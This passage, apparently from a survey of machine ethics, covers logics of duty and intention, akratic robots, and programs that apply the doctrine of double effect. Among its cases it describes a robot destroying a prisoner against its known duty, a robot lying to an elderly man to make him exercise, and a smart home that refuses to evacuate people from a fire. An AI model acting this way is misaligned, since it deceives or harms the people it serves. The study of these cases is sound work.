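Luck and d'Inverno also report a warning from the computer scientist Aaron Sloman that an agent can come to value a subgoal as an end in itself because it has lost the record of its reason for pursuing it. For example, a care robot that stored "visit at nine" but not the prescription that was the reason for the visit might keep visiting after the course of tablets ended.

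### The deontic cognitive event calculus

Logics of belief, desire and intention traditionally have no operator for obligation. A group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute around Selmer Bringsjord, who proposed that robots act only on proved permission, has developed a logic that has one. They call it the deontic cognitive event calculus. Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, set out its operators, of which these matter most here:

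- K(a, t, φ) and B(a, t, φ): agent a knows, or believes, at time t that φ.
- D(a, t, holds(f, t′)): a desires at t that condition f hold at t′.
- I(a, t, happens(action(a∗, α), t′)): a intends at t to do α at t′.
- O(a, t, φ, happens(action(a∗, α), t′)): a ought, given φ, to do α at t′.

Other operators cover perception, speech and common knowledge. The "event calculus" in the name is an older method for reasoning about change, in which actions start and stop conditions. For example, giving a tablet starts the condition of being medicated, which lasts until another event ends it.

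The asterisk marks thoughts an agent has about itself as itself. The philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, thinking that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess. He had a reason to look in his own trolley only when he realised that he was that shopper. Similarly, a robot could believe that the robot in room 12 ought to call a nurse and do nothing, because it doesn't know that it is in room 12.

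In this notation, an agent can desire a condition but can intend only its own acts. The robot can desire that the patient be asleep, but it can intend only an act such as dimming the lights. The group later relaxed this restriction, because the doctrine of double effect concerns whether an agent intends the results of its acts.

Logicians use possible worlds to explain obligation, and the standard account of belief uses them too. On this account, an agent believes whatever is true in every world compatible with its beliefs, so every agent believes all the truths of logic, however complicated. Bello and colleagues reject this account and define each operator by the inferences it allows. From "a knows φ" one may infer that φ is true and that a believes it. From "a perceives φ" one may infer that a knows φ. If one agent tells another that φ, the second believes that the first believes φ. A proof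 built from such steps can also serve as an explanation for the people who have to rely on the robot.

The change solves only part of the problem. Another rule gives an agent the belief that Q whenever it believes P and believes that P implies Q, and this rule can be applied any number of times. In the calculus, agents therefore still believe many conclusions that no real program would have had time to reach.

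*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes a theorem prover that runs the calculus on a computer. It temporarily replaces every statement about beliefs or duties with a plain symbol, hands the result to an ordinary prover, and then applies the calculus's special rules. The replacement prevents the common mistake of swapping two names for the same person inside a belief. A robot may believe the night nurse is in the ward without believing Ms Lee is there, even if Ms Lee is the night nurse. A prover that treated belief like any other relation would infer the second belief from the first. The paper leaves a proof of the method's soundness and completeness to future work.

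### Whether recognising a duty must move the agent

One rule of the calculus, numbered R14, leads from duty to intention. In shortened notation, with α standing for the agent's doing α at t′, it is:

B(a, t, φ), B(a, t, O(a∗, t, φ, α)), O(a, t, φ, α) ⊢ K(a, t, I(a∗, t, α))

For example, suppose the robot believes that the patient is in pain and that it ought to call a nurse if she is. Suppose also that it really does have this duty. Then the robot knows that it intends to call a nurse. Since whatever an agent knows is true, it does intend to call one.

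Philosophers have long argued over a similar claim, motivational internalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* defines as the view that nobody can sincerely make a moral judgement without being moved, at least a little, to act on it. Externalists think that most people do want to do what they judge right, but that someone could sincerely make such a judgement without wanting to act on it. Most internalists hold a weak version of their view, in which other desires can outweigh the motivation, and depression or weakness of will can defeat it.

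R14 is much stronger than weak internalism because it produces an intention, not merely some inclination. It is also narrower in one way, since it applies only when the duty is real. Internalism covers moral judgements even when they are mistaken, so it implies that a man who wrongly thinks he owes his neighbour money should feel some inclination to pay. R14 is therefore closer to a view that the philosopher J. L. Mackie attributed to Plato, on which knowing the good is enough to make people pursue it, whatever else they want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers uniformly reject the idea that grasping a moral requirement produces overriding motivation.

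The standard counterexample to internalism is the amoralist, someone who makes moral judgements but isn't motivated by them. Externalists argue that such people are imaginable and therefore possible. Internalists reply that a supposed amoralist either doesn't understand moral words or is using them in an "inverted commas" sense. On their view, an unrepentant criminal who tells the judge that what he did was "wrong", hoping for a shorter sentence, isn't making a moral judgement.

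A programmer could easily build something like an amoralist, a program that correctly sorts acts into permitted and forbidden and answers nurses' questions about them, but never uses the results to decide what it does. This shows that R14 is a design decision, since a robot without that rule, or some substitute for it, may reach the right moral conclusions and fail to act on them. It doesn't refute internalism, because an internalist can say that the program only keeps track of what nurses call forbidden.

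The philosopher Michael Smith's main argument for internalism is that people's motivation changes when their moral judgments do. If Jones, who protests outside an abortion clinic, becomes convinced that abortion is permissible, people expect her to stop protesting. Externalists can explain this by supposing that good people have a standing desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Smith called such a desire a fetish, because a good person cares directly about things like justice or her friends' welfare. Externalists answered that she can care directly about these things and also want to do what is right.

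A builder could give a robot either R14 or a stored desire to do whatever is obligatory. The two robots would behave alike until someone deleted the stored desire or a stronger desire outweighed it. The second design also fits the Humean view that belief never moves anyone without a desire, whereas R14 has no desire among its premises.

### Akratic robots

Weakness of will, or akrasia, differs from amoralism because the akratic agent cares about doing right but fails to do it. In *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues (2014) held that only persons can suffer from the full condition, since it requires consciousness, but that a badly engineered robot could have a purely "intellectual" version. They worried about a military robot that knows it ought not to execute prisoners in revenge but does so anyway.

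Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, reproduce the definition from that paper. A forbidden act is akratic if the agent meets eight conditions:

1. It believes that it ought to do some other, obligatory act.
2. It desires to do the forbidden act.
3. Doing the forbidden act rules out doing the obligatory one.
4. The agent knows this.
5. When it acts, its desire overrides its belief about what it ought to do.
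6. It does the forbidden act.
7. It does so because of the desire.
8. Later, it believes that it ought to have done the obligatory act instead.

The calculus can express most of these directly. For condition 7, one must be able to prove that the robot does the forbidden act when the desire is among the premises, but not when it is left out. Condition 5 becomes the statement that the robot intends the forbidden act and doesn't intend the obligatory one. This statement gives the outcome of the struggle but doesn't describe the struggle itself. The team called the condition "humbling" and despaired of capturing in logic the surge of emotion people feel at such moments.

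Condition 8, which requires regret, seems unnecessary. Under it, a robot that destroyed a prisoner and lost power a second later would not count as akratic, because it had no time for regret. The philosopher Donald Davidson's definition of akratic, or "incontinent", action, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), has no such requirement. It says that someone acts incontinently if she does one thing intentionally, believes an alternative is open to her, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered.

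The 2014 team's example is Robert, a small humanoid robot ordered to detain any "sparkbot" it meets and keep it unharmed. Sparkbots have knocked Robert over and damaged it, so it has a desire to destroy them. Robert captures a sparkbot and proves that it ought not to destroy it, but does so anyway.

R14 makes it hard to tell this story consistently. If Robert really ought to hold the prisoner unharmed, and believes both this and that the circumstances creating the duty hold, then R14 implies that it intends to do so, which contradicts condition 5. The contradiction disappears if the duty isn't real, but then robots could be weak-willed only about duties they don't actually have. It also disappears if Robert no longer believes in the duty when it acts, which the formal version allows because it dates the belief earlier, but that would be a change of mind rather than weakness of will. The remaining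 option is to weaken R14.

The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that judging "I ought to do this" includes giving oneself a command, and that nobody can sincerely accept such a command and then not carry it out when able to. On his view, people who seem to act against their own judgment either can't resist or are using "ought" only to report what convention requires, without endorsing it. As an objection, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an example from J. L. Austin, in which a man at a college dinner takes two portions of ice cream when there is one for each diner. He may be going against his principles, but he doesn't lose control of himself, and people often give in to temptation calmly.

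As printed, the calculus matches Hare's view. Under rule R13, an agent that intends to do something perceives itself doing it. It knows whatever it perceives, and whatever it knows is true, so an agent that intends an act performs it. Together with R14, this means that every agent does every duty it correctly recognises. The designers can't have wanted this result, since Bello and colleagues describe a robot that intends to help an injured comrade but assaults the comrade instead because a virus has taken over its controls. They probably meant R13 to express only that agents are aware of what they are intentionally doing.

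By 2019, the simplified logic of Govindarajulu and colleagues included a weaker rule, under which an agent that believes it has a duty and that the circumstances for it hold acquires the *goal* of fulfilling it. The duty no longer has to be real, so the rule also covers mistaken judgements, as internalism does. An agent can also fail to pursue a goal, so Robert could have the goal of holding the prisoner unharmed and still act on its desire for revenge. The rule is roughly weak internalism, and it allows for akrasia but still excludes the amoralist.

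Davidson weakened a different step. He accepted that people who judge one act better than another want more to do it, and that people who want more to do one act will do that one if they do either intentionally. But he distinguished judging an act better outright from judging it better "all things considered", which he took to be conditional on the agent's reasons. An akratic person makes the conditional judgement without the outright one. Obligations in the calculus are also conditional, so a builder who followed Davidson would stop the program from automatically forming an intention from "given these facts, I ought".

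Engineers want to prevent akrasia, which the Rensselaer group traces to faulty design. Robert began as a rescue robot with a module for self-defence, and its handlers later added a module for managing detainees. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, show how modules that are harmless separately can go wrong together. One module obliges a healthcare robot to take care of a patient's needs. Another records that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way of earning any. Each module passes when checked separately, but a theorem prover that receives everything at once finds a contradiction, because the robot would have to sell drugs illegally and its designers have forbidden illegal acts. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose an "ethical substrate", a layer in the operating system that checks all the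 modules together.

The check is useful, but the example is a conflict between a duty and a prohibition. A robot that sold the drugs would be obeying one of its instructions, not giving in to a desire. Research on people gives some support to the idea that akrasia comes from badly matched parts. Haas (2014), in *Weakness of Will*, drew on computational modelling and neuroscience to argue that people act against their better judgement when separate brain systems interact badly.

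### Side effects that become intentions

A logic can also have the opposite problem of giving agents too many intentions. In Olson's logic of Kantian ethics, willing is closed under entailment, so if φ implies ψ, whoever wills φ also wills ψ. Suppose the patient's tablet relieves her pain but makes her drowsy, and the robot wills to give it for the pain relief.

1. Does(robot, giveTablet) → Drowsy(patient)
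2. Wills(robot, Does(robot, giveTablet)) → Wills(robot, Drowsy(patient))

Line 1 follows because giving the tablet causes drowsiness, and line 2 follows from line 1 by closure. The robot therefore wills the drowsiness, just as if it had drugged her to keep her quiet. A program using this rule couldn't apply the doctrine of double effect, which depends on the difference between intended effects and foreseen side effects.

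Olson defends closure by arguing that an agent who is committed to a state of affairs and knows what it entails must also be committed to what it entails. But the formula doesn't require the agent to know this. On this formula, if the tablet causes an allergic reaction that nobody could have foreseen, the robot wills the reaction too.

Applied to ordinary facts in this way, the rule has the even stranger result that Karli, the would-be traveller in Olson's example, can't will to have travel money if she has none. In classical logic a conditional with a false first part is true, so if she has no travel money, "if Karli has travel money, she doesn't have it" is true. By closure, if she wills to have the money, she also wills not to have it, and Olson's rules forbid willing both a thing and its opposite. Adding dates to the formulas would help only partly, since agents could still will only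 what was actually going to happen.

One remedy is to apply closure only where φ → ψ is a truth of logic, as modal logicians usually do. This would block both derivations, because it isn't a truth of logic that the tablet causes drowsiness. But Olson's proof about false promises applies closure to ordinary facts, such as the fact that somebody else wants travel money, so it would have to be reworked.

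The Rensselaer calculus has no closure rule for intention. This blocks the derivation, but it also means that a robot can intend to give the tablet without intending to fetch it from the cupboard. Another part of the program has to supply that step.

In 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed a third remedy, which defines intention by persistence. An agent that intends something keeps trying until it succeeds or gives up for a recognised reason. If the patient stays alert after taking the tablet, a robot that intended drowsiness looks for another sedative, while one that only foresaw it does nothing further. This matches how people distinguish intended effects from foreseen ones, and observers can test for intention by watching the robot's behaviour.

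A builder can also deal with the problem when the program judges an act. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) allow an act with bad effects only if one can't prove that the agent intends any of them, and can prove that they aren't a means to the good ones. An act can pass the first half of this test because its description is incomplete. If the description leaves out a robot's wish to keep the patient quiet, the prover finds no proof of a bad intention.

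### Character as a learned trait

A virtue such as honesty is supposed to last longer than a desire or an intention. In *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2019), Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and two colleagues used the calculus to describe how a machine might acquire a virtue. They followed philosophers who explain virtue by pointing to exemplars, people whom others admire. In outline, a learner admires another agent when it approves of something that agent has done, and an agent it has admired often enough becomes an exemplar. The learner then looks for traits in the exemplar's behavior. A trait links a kind of situation to a kind of action, such as telling the truth when asked a question. Once the machine has learned a trait, it acts the same way in such situations.

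This avoids writing a rule for every situation, but the result depends on what the learner admires. If it approves of actions because they turn out well, it may take a lucky liar as its exemplar. The pattern also leaves out the reasons for acting. A shopkeeper who gives correct change because he fears inspectors and one who does so because he is honest show the same link between situation and action, so a robot could learn either trait from either man. Some virtue theorists hold that a virtuous person's judgements motivate her because they belong to a wider understanding of how to live, which a list of such links doesn't contain.

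In *Can Phronetic Robots be Engineered by Computational Logicians?*, Bringsjord acknowledged a similar difficulty with practical wisdom, the skill of judging well in particular cases. He described it as holistic, affective, balanced and creative, but conceded that this description is informal and that engineering practical wisdom would require a formal one.

### Whether the symbols move anything

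Many people would object that none of this gives a machine motives. D(robot, …) is a string that a programmer chose to call a desire. If the programmer renamed it X17 throughout, the robot would behave exactly as before, and nobody would think it wanted anything. Simon (2020), in *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots*, similarly argues that robots lack the intentionality and free will that moral agency requires. Bringsjord partly agrees, since he denies that robots can be persons and allows them only an "intellectual" akrasia.

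Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, reply that renaming shows only that a name doesn't make something a desire, which they never disputed. In their view, a state is a desire because of how it is connected to perception, to other states and to action. Sloman held that the key feature of a motive is its role in processing, not the representation itself. These roles are often described by "direction of fit". A belief that disagrees with the world should change, whereas a desire that disagrees with the world leads the agent to try to change the world. A robot treats two stored entries in these ways if it revises one when its camera contradicts it and drives across the ward to make the other true.

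If functionalists are right, whether a program has desires depends on how it works, and some of the systems here meet that standard better than others. In Luck and d'Inverno's framework, the strength of a motivation helps determine which goals the agent adopts. Intention has a real role in the calculus too, since Bello and colleagues add a rule that an agent does what it intends if it isn't already busy with something else. But desire has almost no role, because it appears in none of the fifteen rules they print. The group holds that rules of inference give an operator its meaning, so D means very little until someone writes further rules for it, as the example of Robert requires.

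The functionalist reply doesn't show that a robot feels anything when it fails to get what it "wants". Critics who think a real motive has to be felt, or that something has to matter to the agent, will not accept an account based on functional roles, however detailed. The narrower claim that the symbols don't affect what the robot does is easier to check. An engineer can delete the stored desire, leave everything else in place, and see whether the robot still acts.

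## Systems run on worked moral dilemmas

Many machine-ethics papers support a system by walking through how it handles a moral dilemma. Researchers often have the system apply the doctrine of double effect, because doing so requires it to work out both which effects are harmful and which ones the agent intends.

The usual dilemmas are versions of the trolley problem, which goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is about to kill several people. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. Both acts kill one person and save more, but the doctrine of double effect allows the switch and forbids the push, because only the push uses harm as a means. A programmer therefore has to define "means", and the definitions researchers have tried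 sometimes give different results.

### Four conditions and a missing fifth

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote the doctrine in the deontic cognitive event calculus, the Rensselaer group's logic of belief, intention and duty. An act passes if it meets four conditions:

1. The act is not forbidden.
2. Its net utility, added up to a chosen time horizon, exceeds a threshold γ.
3. The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones.
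4. No bad effect is a means to a good one.

They also stated a fifth condition informally, that the agent would rather the situation were different so that it didn't have to act this way. They thought this captured an important part of how people use the doctrine, but left it out of the program because it requires hard reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances. A robot that was indifferent to emergencies and did nothing to avoid the next one could meet the other four conditions.

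In their simulations, two people stand on the main track. A death has a utility of −1, everything else counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.5, so saving two people at the loss of one is a sufficient gain. Each case took just under forty formulas to describe. One formula states that the agent ought to save the two people, and a rule of the calculus derives an intention from this duty once the agent recognises it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have liked the program to derive the duty from more basic premises, but they noted that experimenters also tell human participants to save the people.

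The program allowed the switch and rejected the push, which differed only on the fourth condition. Simulating the events took at most about a second. Checking the condition on means took half a second for the switch and about a twentieth of a second for the push. These times are encouraging for forty formulas, but the two researchers expected efficiency problems in larger cases, since no procedure can settle every question in first-order logic.

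Checking the third condition requires access to the agent's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a dog or a person. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car complies with the doctrine. An inspector who sees only the cars' behaviour can't tell them apart, and asking the cars would mean trusting their answers.

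### Removing the objects

The Rensselaer program tests whether a bad effect is a means to a later good one by deleting every fact that mentions the objects involved in the bad effect, then checking whether the good effect still comes about. (The printed formula keeps those facts and deletes the others, but the accompanying explanation makes the intention clear.) In the switch case, the bad effect is the death of the man on the side track. When the program deletes the facts about him, the trolley still leaves the main track and the two people live, so his death is a side effect. In the footbridge case, deleting the facts about the man leaves nothing to stop the trolley, so his death is a means.

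Govindarajulu and Bringsjord called the definition "far from perfect" and gave the example of someone breaking a window by hitting it with a bat. The test correctly finds that the blow caused it to break, but it does so by deleting the window as well as the bat, and a window that doesn't exist can't break. They thought the definition still worked here, though less intuitively.

The test works less well in medicine. Suppose a tablet makes a patient drowsy and relieves her pain half an hour later. The drowsiness involves the patient, so the program deletes every fact about her. This also removes the pain relief, so the program classifies the drowsiness as a means to that relief. A care robot using this test would have to refuse to give most drugs whose side effects precede their benefits, although doctors commonly cite the doctrine to justify giving them.

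For programs that plan a sequence of actions, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketched another definition, under which a bad effect is a means to a good one if some action in the plan requires the bad effect and a later action produces the good one. The two actions need not be connected, so if a robot must wake a patient to weigh her and then waters her plants, waking her counts as a means to watering them. In a plan with only one action, nothing can count as a means, so if a single push killed the man and saved the others, his death would not count as a means to saving them.

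### Removing the event

Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*, remove the harmful event and leave the person in place. Their program tests whether the good result would still have come about if the harm had not happened. If it would not, the harm was a means. The program first infers the background conditions that explain what has been observed and holds them fixed. It then changes its description of the case so that the harm doesn't occur, and works out what follows. This handles the tablet correctly, because the patient's pain would have eased even if she had stayed alert.

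They applied the test to a case called Loop, in which the side track curves back towards the five people in danger. A heavy man is sitting on the side track, and his body will stop the trolley. If the trolley had not hit him, the five would have died, so hitting him is a means of saving them, and double effect forbids diverting the trolley. But according to Pereira and Saptawijaya, most moral philosophers think diverting it is permissible.

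The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a doctrine of triple effect to allow the diversion in Loop. Kamm distinguished acting *in order that* an effect will occur from acting *because* it will occur. The bystander in Loop diverts the trolley because it will hit the man, but she does nothing to put him in its way. Pereira and Saptawijaya capture this with a second counterfactual, checking whether the trolley would have missed the man if nobody had pushed him. In Loop he was already on the track and would have been hit anyway, so the program allows the diversion. In a variant called Loop-Push, the bystander also has to push him onto the empty side track. He would have been safe without the push, so the program forbids the act under both doctrines.

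Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that triple effect allows harm as a means if the agent doesn't explicitly intend it, and that their version covers triple effect. Deleting their fourth condition would give roughly that doctrine and allow the diversion in Loop. But it would also allow the footbridge push, which failed only that condition in their simulation. Pereira and Saptawijaya's second counterfactual avoids this result.

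### Causal models in HERA

HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents") is a software library for evaluating the same case under several ethical principles. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe each case as a network of true-or-false variables for actions and consequences. Each consequence has an equation that determines whether it occurs, and the programmer supplies utilities and a list of intended effects. One event is a "but-for" cause of another if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first. A harm is a means if it is a but-for cause of something good.

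In the equations for the switch case, the one man dies if the switch is thrown, and the five die if it is not. If the program sets the man's death to false, the five still survive, so his death is a side effect and HERA allows the act.

The paper doesn't include the footbridge case, but its definitions can be applied to it. The push makes the trolley hit the man, and the collision kills him and stops the trolley. If the programmer attaches the negative utility to the man's death, HERA allows the push, because the trolley would still have stopped if he had survived the collision, so his death isn't a means. If the programmer attaches the negative utility to the collision, HERA forbids the push. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness: someone who pushes the man can say she needed only his body in the way, not his death. Pereira and Saptawijaya's test has the same weakness, which they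 avoid by counting the collision as the harm. The Rensselaer test gives the intended verdict under either description, because it removes the man.

Lindner and colleagues used a sinking boat instead. The crew can save three passengers by throwing the heaviest person overboard, and otherwise all four will drown. HERA's version of double effect allows this because the victim would have died anyway, so throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death. By the same reasoning, a man who shoots someone already dying of poison doesn't cause the death. The team knew of more elaborate definitions of cause that deal with such cases, but considered them unnecessary for their examples.

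In a third case, a robot persuades the elderly Mr. Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't. Double effect forbids the lie because his false belief is a means to his health. A utilitarian calculation permits it, since the false belief has a value of −1 and his health a value of 5. Lindner and colleagues regard such disagreements as useful because a robot whose principles conflict can hesitate and ask a person.

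### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, report a failure their group encountered while rebuilding HERA in another system. Their program controls a smart home in which a fire breaks out after dark. The house can turn on the lights and try to evacuate the occupants, who can leave only if they can see. Having the lights on has a utility of −1 because they use electricity, and the occupants' safety has a utility of 10.

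The builders expected the house to turn on the lights and get everyone out, but it classed this as impermissible. Having the lights on was both a negative consequence and a step in getting people to safety, so turning them on counted as using harm as a means. The doctrine sets no minimum level of harm, so a penny's worth of electricity was enough to stop the evacuation.

Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue against the idea that a system is correct once the people affected by it have approved its values and rules. Each entry in the model looks sensible on its own, and many people would have approved the list without noticing what it implied. The researchers involved initially disagreed on a remedy, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on. If the lights somehow used no power, the occupants could still see, so the electricity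 use would no longer count as a means of letting them see.

That remedy separates a harm from the event that produces it, which also lets a programmer excuse the footbridge push by separating the man's death from the collision. Someone who wants the house to evacuate and the push to remain forbidden needs a reason to make the separation only for the house, and HERA's definition of a means doesn't include one.

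### Following the chain of events

A third group of researchers traces what an act actually causes, without asking what would otherwise have happened. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, encoded the footbridge dilemma this way. Their program's output records that the crash into the pushed man prevents the crash into the group further along, and marks the push as impermissible. In this encoding the collision kills the man directly, so the problem of closeness doesn't arise.

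The same team published a more general system in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (2017). Its double-effect rules forbid an act if it is bad in itself, if its overall effects are bad, or if it causes a bad event that leads to a good one. The rules don't represent intention separately, because the team treats using an event as a means as equivalent to intending it. They would therefore allow the dog-hating car to swerve, since the dog's death doesn't help save the person.

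The table compares the four approaches. Some of the verdicts come from published runs, and the rest follow from the definitions.

| Case | Rensselaer program | Counterfactual program | HERA | Event-chain program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Footbridge | forbidden | forbidden if the collision is the harm | forbidden if the collision is the harm | forbidden if the collision is the harm |
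| Tablet that causes drowsiness, then relief | forbidden | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Dog-hating car hits the dog | forbidden | allowed | forbidden | allowed |

Instead of the trolley problem, Berreby and colleagues' 2017 demonstration used a doctor who must choose among three experimental treatments. Out of 100 patients, Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. Thirty of Gamma's cures depend on organs taken from the patients it kills. If cures and deaths count equally, the doctrine of double effect permits only Beta, because Alpha kills more people than it cures and Gamma uses deaths as a means. Under act utilitarianism, only the total matters, so the doctor should choose Gamma.

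The team then changed one part of the program so that it tested whether an event violates anyone's right to life, instead of whether the event is helpful. Double effect now allowed Alpha as well as Beta, and act utilitarianism switched from Gamma to Alpha. This happened because the program counts an event as good if it involves people without violating their right, so the 65 patients whom Alpha leaves as ill as before add 65 points in its favour. Few defenders of a right to life would count an ineffective treatment as good, but the program's separate parts at least make it possible to find where the odd verdict came from.

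### Kant's ban on using people

Kant's second formula, after the universal-law test, forbids treating people merely as means and requires treating them as ends too. Lindner and Bentzen (2018) added this rule to HERA in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*. The programmer lists the agent's goals and records whom each action or consequence benefits or harms. The agent treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals benefits her and none harms her. Anyone whom an act treats as a means must also be treated as an end.

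Lindner and Bentzen offer two readings of "treated as a means". On the first, something that affects the person must help to cause the agent's goal. On the second, it is enough that a direct consequence of the act affects her. In the trolley case, the first reading allows pulling the switch because the death of the man on the side track doesn't help to save the five. The second forbids it because the act affects him and no goal benefits him.

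The first verdict depends on a small choice in the encoding. Lindner and Bentzen record that the man's death affects him, but not that pulling the switch does. Yet in their model of a false promise, they record the act of borrowing as itself harming the lender. If they had treated the switch the same way, pulling it would both affect the man and cause the rescue, and the first reading would forbid it too.

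This principle is sometimes stricter than double effect and sometimes more lenient. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers because her delight will please Celia. Nobody is harmed, but the principle forbids the act because Bob uses Alice without having her happiness as a goal. The act becomes permissible once the programmer adds Alice's happiness to Bob's goals. The principle also permits Bob to have his leg amputated to survive, because he benefits from the goal, whereas double effect forbids a harmful means. Lindner and Bentzen accept that the principle is demanding, since it requires a taxi passenger to have the driver's earnings among her goals. They also admit that they can't represent Kant's duty to develop one's talents, because a gifted artist who lazes about isn't using anybody.

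Berreby and colleagues wrote a stricter version, which forbids any act that causes an event involving someone unless that event is the act's aim. It rules out all three treatments. It would also rule out a treatment that cured 99 patients and had no effect on the hundredth, because the doctor wasn't aiming to leave anyone unchanged.

### The ETHICAA judgement process

All these programs judge an act without saying much about how an agent would come to consider it. The French research project ETHICAA built moral judgement into a belief-desire-intention agent. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017), in *Ethics and autonomous agents*, divide the process into four stages:

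1. *Awareness.* The agent turns the state of the world into beliefs and desires.
2. *Evaluation.* It works out which actions would satisfy a desire and which are possible.
3. *Goodness.* It applies its values and moral rules to the actions. A value support links an action in a given situation to a value, as giving to a poor person supports generosity. A moral rule then rates the action or the value, for instance as moral or immoral.
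4. *Rightness.* Each ethical principle accepts or rejects each action, in the light of the earlier results. The agent ranks its principles and chooses the action that does best by that ranking.

In the last two stages, what is good can differ from what is right. For example, an agent may hold that stealing is bad and still judge it permissible for a starving orphan to take an apple. An agent can also judge another agent by running the process with the other agent's values or principles instead of its own.

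Boissier and colleagues illustrate the final stage with the murderer at the door. The householder can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer, and has three ranked principles. The highest is double effect, the next is to avoid anything a moral rule forbids, and the last is to do anything that a rule or desire supports. Telling the truth satisfies the first and last, and lying satisfies only the last. Refusing satisfies all three, so the agent refuses. Without the second principle, telling the truth would have been as right as refusing. Double effect surprisingly permits telling the truth, even though that sends the killer to his victim, and the example doesn't show how this follows from the principle.

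The team also wrote a running program about Robin Hood, who can give, steal, tax, court or wait. He wants to court Marian and to rob the rich. One moral rule favours generosity towards the poor, and Paul is the only poor person. No possible action is both desired and moral. Robin next prefers a moral act that he doesn't particularly desire but wouldn't regret, so the program tells him to give to Paul. If Paul stopped being poor without becoming rich, the program would treat courting Marian and robbing Prince John as equally right. The program records that stealing is ungenerous, but nothing in the example makes robbing a rich man immoral.

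The awareness stage has been described but not implemented. Instead, the programmers typed in Robin's beliefs, including who is poor, who is married and who is a noble.

### Who picks out the relevant facts

The main weakness of these demonstrations is that people enter the beliefs by hand, and most of the systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed needed similar preparation. Before a program receives a trolley case, someone has already decided which facts matter (the number of people, but not the colour of the trolley), which effects count as harms, and what the agent intends. Briggs argues in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* that even a perfect moral reasoner would fail if it received the wrong facts, and that supplying the right ones may take most of the effort.

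Briggs imagines a robot with a single rule, chosen to keep the ethics trivial: don't knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to your operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down a red tower that belongs to somebody else, but it knocks the tower over when the operator turns it to face that way and orders it to go straight ahead. A programmer can add the missing inference, but the red tower may also be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower may fall on it. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action are relevant without going through all of them. Adding rules to catch more of these harms may leave the robot unable to finish its reasoning.

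The operator can also lie. A robot that believes everything it is told will knock down the red tower if the operator says that its camera is faulty and the tower is really green. If the robot trusts its camera, the operator can claim that the owner gave him the tower. Briggs's next robot stops believing anyone who has given it a forbidden order, which defeats the liar but makes the robot useless to an honest person who forgot which tower was which. To tell them apart, it would have to infer whether the operator knows the rule, realises what the order will do and still wants it done. The robots are imaginary, so the argument shows what can go wrong but not how often. But it applies to double effect, since someone who can mislead a robot about the likely consequences can get it to approve almost anything.

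Berreby and colleagues also make part of this complaint about earlier programs, including one by Pereira and a co-author. That program forbade intentional killing, but it identified an intentional killing by a label that the programmer had attached to the action's outcome, so the moral judgement was already in the input. Berreby and colleagues instead divided their program into four models. Two describe what happens and what causes what, without any moral terms. The other two contain a theory of what is good and a theory of what is right. The programmer describes the treatments and their results, and the program infers that Gamma uses deaths as a means. The same moral rules can be applied to a new dilemma once the programmer has described it.

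This improves on labelling the verdict, because the program has to find the chain from deaths to organs to cures, and somebody who disagrees with its conclusion can challenge a particular fact or rule. But the program takes over less of the programmer's work than the team hoped. The supposedly neutral description already states which events "involve" people, and under the Kantian rule that entry alone can forbid a treatment. The programmer also has to state the doctor's aims and how much weight each value gets.

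*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) points out that HERA has the same limitation, because people must build its causal models and the agent can't revise them when circumstances change. Lindner and colleagues acknowledged the problem and took a first step towards letting the robot learn the utilities. Their robot starts by giving equal probability to four models, which differ on whether cakes and deaths are good or bad. It then sees one person praise a cake and another condemn a killing. Under the principle of double effect, its confidence that baking is permissible rises from 50% to 80%, while its confidence that killing three people is permissible falls from 50% to 20%. More observations would presumably lower the second figure further. But the programmers still told the robot which events to watch, what counted as praise and how reliable that praise was.

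Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, treats what the objection describes as the goal. On this view, the designers supply the ethics by choosing the rules or utilities, and the machine only has to behave as an ethical person would. Such machines can be built now, whereas ones that work out their own morality may be a long way off. This is a reasonable aim for a smart home, but it makes it more important that designers foresee what their choices imply. Dennis and Fisher's group learned only after building their smart home that it would leave people in a fire.

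## Mathematical proof about ethical programs

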